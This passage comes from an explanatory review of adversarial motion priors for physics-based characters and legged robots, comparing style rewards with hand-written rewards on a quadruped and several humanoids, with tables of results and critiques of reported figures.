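| Walk to a target and hit it | Walking and punching | 0.73 |
| Dribble a ball to a target | Walking, jogging and running | 0.78 |
| Dribble a ball to a target | A shambling zombie | 0.60 |
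| Cross stepping stones | Jumping | 0.56 |
| Cross stepping stones | Cartwheels | 0.43 |
| Cross an obstacle course | Running, leaping and rolling | 0.27 |

The first three rows show the effect of the clips. With the full set of 56 clips from eight people, the character walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5. With only walking clips it never ran, so it missed the higher target speeds, and with only running clips it missed the lower ones.

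The policy could also combine clips. The character learned to walk up to a target and punch it without a motion planner, although no recording showed a person doing both. After Peng and colleagues added clips of people getting up, the character also learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forward, which none of the clips showed.

To measure how closely AMP copies a motion, Peng and colleagues trained policies on one clip at a time with no task reward. The table gives the average joint position error in metres, after aligning the timing of the policy's motion with the clip.

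| Motion | Motion tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Run | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Spin kick | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| Back flip | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Side flip | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Front flip | 0.278 | 0.425 |
| Dog, trot | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| Tyrannosaurus, turn | 0.098 | 0.284 |

AMP had lower pose error than motion tracking on only two of the 20 motions, the side flip and a spin. Peng and colleagues describe its quality as comparable to tracking, and this is fair for most motions, where the two methods differ by a few centimetres. The measure also favours tracking, because the tracking reward is based on pose error.

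The gradient penalty was the most important component. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motions had visible flaws. Including velocities in the discriminator's input also mattered for some skills, although two successive poses should in principle be enough to compute them. Without velocities, a character trained on a clip of a roll could end up holding a fixed pose on the ground.

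### Replacing a hand-written reward on a four-legged robot

Reinforcement learning often produces movements that work in a simulator but would damage a real robot. Engineers usually prevent this by adding many penalty terms to the reward and tuning each one. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues tested whether a motion prior could replace these terms on the A1, a small four-legged robot.

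The motion data were 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, adapted to the robot's proportions. The task was to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The task reward had separate terms for the errors in velocity and turning. It had a weight of 0.35, and the style reward had a weight of 0.65. Training took 16 hours on one graphics card, which simulated about 4.2 years of walking.

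Escontrela and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on a published reward with 13 hand-written style terms, and with one trained on the task reward alone. They measured energy use in simulation by the cost of transport, which is the power used by the motors divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with AMP | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
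| Speed with the hand-written reward | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed with the task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport with AMP | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport with the hand-written reward | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport with the task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

The policy without a style reward followed the commands most accurately, but it moved by vibrating its legs against the ground, which was too violent to try on the real robot. The AMP policy used 21% to 32% less energy than the policy trained with the hand-written reward and was about equally accurate. It tended to move slightly too slowly, while the policy trained with the hand-written reward moved slightly too fast.

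On the real robot, the AMP policy followed a route with sharp turns and changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. It also followed speeds that did not appear in the clips of the dog.

Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy saved energy by copying movements that evolution had made efficient. Their comparison covers only one hand-written reward, and a version with a heavier penalty on torque might have used less energy. A dog's movements also may not be efficient for a machine with a different weight distribution and no tendons.

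### Humanoid robots

Humanoids are harder to control than four-legged robots because they have more joints and fall more easily. Three studies from 2026 used motion priors on humanoids, and all three kept hand-written reward terms.

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, tested a motion prior on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The reward was 0.9 times the task reward, which already included penalties for effort and instability, plus 0.1 times AMP's style reward. They trained the prior on 127 clips of people walking. They also developed a curriculum that tilts gravity by up to 5° early in training, as if the robot were walking downhill, and then removes the tilt. They trained policies with and without the prior and with and without the curriculum, three times per combination. The table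 shows results for forward walking in simulation and compares the cost of transport at matching speeds.

| Training | Cost of transport | Speed error (m/s) | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02% |
| Curriculum | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07% |
| AMP | 0.498 | 0.256 | 16.0% |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.6% |

AMP alone lowered the cost of transport by about 12% but more than doubled the speed error. The robot failed to make progress in 16% of episodes, though this rate varied widely between training runs. Choi and colleagues attribute both problems to slower acceleration. The AMP policy also followed sideways commands poorly, perhaps because the clips showed only forward walking. Adding the curriculum to AMP made the policy more reliable, and the two components worked better together than either did alone.

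With AMP, the robot used less energy because it pushed off with its ankle at the end of each step, as people do, and its knees did less of the work. The ankle's share of the positive work done by the hip, knee and ankle rose from 5.4% to 10.8%, still far below the 40% to 50% reported for human walking. Choi and colleagues point out that AMP scores how similar the movement is, not the work the motors do, and the human figures include energy stored in tendons, which the robot does not have.

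On the physical robot, AMP alone reduced the cost of transport by 10% when walking forward, 19% backward and 17% sideways. Together, AMP and the curriculum reduced the forward cost of transport by 25%. Each result comes from a single policy and two to six walks per direction, so the differences between directions may be due to chance.

The discriminator's inputs need not describe poses. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposed adversarial dynamics priors for recovering from pushes. Its discriminator takes as input the speed of the robot's centre of mass, the robot's angular momentum, the forces on its feet and whether each foot touches the ground, over eight successive time steps. The reference data come from an optimiser that plans walking motions for a simplified physical model, not from people. The style reward has the same formula as AMP's, apart from a scale factor.

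Lee and colleagues pushed a simulated G1 in four directions and measured the largest push it survived more than 80% of the time. The success rates and recovery times below are for a push of 99 newton-seconds, which changes the speed of this 33 kg robot by 3 m/s.

| Training | Success rate | 80% threshold (newton-seconds) | Recovery time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 49.5 | 10.52 |
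| Direct reward for matching the same dynamics features | 14.1% | 66.0 | 9.73 |
| AMP | 73.4% | 99.0 | 4.76 |
| Adversarial dynamics prior | 91.4% | 115.5 | 2.48 |

The paper reports a 16.7% higher threshold than AMP and a 47.9% shorter recovery time. The first figure is uncertain because the pushes increased in steps of 16.5 newton-seconds, so a 16.7% gain is a single step. AMP's success rate at 99 newton-seconds was only 73.4%, which contradicts a threshold of 99. If its true threshold was the next step down, the gain would be 40%. The recovery time includes a fixed penalty for every fall, so part of the improvement comes from fewer falls rather than faster recovery.

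AMP's poses in this comparison came from the same optimiser as the dynamics data, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show how the new prior compares with one trained on good motion capture. The new method is also sensitive to its settings. Its success rate fell to 30.5% without the foot-contact input, and to 28.1% when the discriminator received one time step instead of eight. Lee and colleagues demonstrated the method on a real G1, but without measurements.

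*DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a motion prior to help a humanoid cross rough ground without cameras or other terrain sensors. The robot, the 1.2-metre Noetix N2, trained on steps up to 20 cm high, slopes and cobblestones. The task reward had 14 hand-written terms, including penalties for collisions, energy use and abrupt actions. A second network learned to estimate properties the robot cannot measure directly, such as friction and terrain height. Removing the prior lowered the success rate on difficult terrain, but removing the training signal for the second network lowered it more.

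The style reward printed in *DAMP*, max(0, 1 − D/4), is probably a misprint, since it would reward the policy more for looking less like the recorded clips.

These studies support a narrower claim than the title of Escontrela and colleagues' paper. A motion prior replaced most of a hand-written reward for a small four-legged robot that followed speed commands, but on humanoids, researchers have used it as one reward term among many.

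### A manner of moving, not a goal

A style reward scores how a character moves, while the task reward sets its goal. In the corridor example, AMP's discriminator would receive the robot's one-square movement but not its position, so a step past the charger would earn the same style reward as a step toward it. A clip of a person walking to a door contains no information about the door. By changing the task reward, Peng and colleagues used the same clips to train a character both to follow a direction and to dribble a ball.

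The reward also stops distinguishing between behaviors once imitation succeeds, because every step then earns 0.75. Unlike AIRL, AMP does not try to recover a reward for later use, and the user writes the goal by hand.

However, style and goal are not fully separate. The walking clips kept the character from reaching high speeds, and the forward-walking clips may have made Choi and colleagues' robot worse at moving sideways. A style can also bring benefits that are not in the task reward, such as the lower energy use of the robot that copied a dog. The discriminator does not represent energy, so this benefit depends on how well the demonstrator's movements suit the imitator's body.

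### Mode collapse, style weights and retraining

If the clips contain many behaviours, the policy tends to imitate only a few of them, even when others would suit the task better. This is mode collapse, a common problem in generative adversarial networks. Suppose half the clips show walking and half running, and the policy only walks. An optimal discriminator gives the walking steps a probability of 1/3 of being from the clips, which earns a style reward of 0.56 instead of 0.75. With a style weight of 0.5, this lowers the total reward by about 0.10 per step, so a modest gain on the task can outweigh it. Running would earn a style reward close to 1, but the policy would first have to discover it, and the movements between a walk and a run may look like neither.

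Merel and colleagues trained one policy on several behaviours by giving the discriminator a label for each behaviour. A policy commanded to run is then not rewarded for walking well, but someone has to label the motion clips. Lee and colleagues gave their discriminator the commanded speed, which has a similar effect.

Choosing the style weight is a second difficulty. Escontrela and colleagues used 0.65, Peng and colleagues 0.5 and Choi and colleagues 0.1, and the right value depends on how far the task departs from the clips. Suppose the clips show only walking at 1 m/s and the command is 2 m/s. Walking earns a style reward of 0.75 and, under an exponential speed reward like Escontrela and colleagues', a task reward of 0.37. Running earns 0.1 for style and 1 for the task.

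| Style weight | Total for walking | Total for running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

With the larger weight, the robot ignores the command. With the smaller one, it obeys but has little reason to move naturally.

A third limitation is that Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator for every policy. In principle a motion prior should be reusable, because its inputs contain no information about the task. But a policy for another task may move in ways that the old discriminator was never trained to reject, and the discriminator may have lost its ability to recognize poor movement, as GAIL's did on HalfCheetah. According to *NaP-Control* (2026), controllers based on imitation or adversarial learning typically also need a separate policy for each task.

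### Reusable motion priors

Motion data can be built into the controller instead of the reward. Peng and colleagues compared AMP with a design in which a low-level controller first learns to reproduce the clips, and a high-level controller then learns each new task by giving it instructions. Training the low-level controller took 300 million steps, but new tasks then took less time to learn than with AMP, and final performance was similar. The movements were sometimes less natural, because the high-level controller could give instructions that the low-level one had not seen in training. *NaP-Control* describes later versions of this idea, such as PULSE, which compresses a large set of motions into a reusable model of natural actions. It finds that such models often limit the range and smoothness of the motion.

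Two methods from 2025 change the reward. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* returns to tracking a clip, but its discriminator learns how to weigh the errors. The discriminator receives the difference between the character's motion and the reference motion, and its only positive example is a difference of zero. This replaces the hand-tuned measure of pose error that made tracking laborious. Because the character has to follow a specific reference, the method is better suited to copying a motion accurately than to combining clips to complete a task.

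*SMP* (score-matching motion priors) addresses the need for retraining. It trains a diffusion model on the clips alone, then freezes the model and uses it to compute style rewards for many tasks. It can do this because score matching learns the data distribution without negative examples, whereas a discriminator needs a policy's motions to compare with the clips. Freezing the model also keeps the reward fixed while the policy learns.

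Freezing the model allows the policy to exploit its errors, as the previous section explained. AMP's discriminator would learn to reject unnatural movements as soon as the policy began to produce them, but a frozen prior has to score them correctly from the start.
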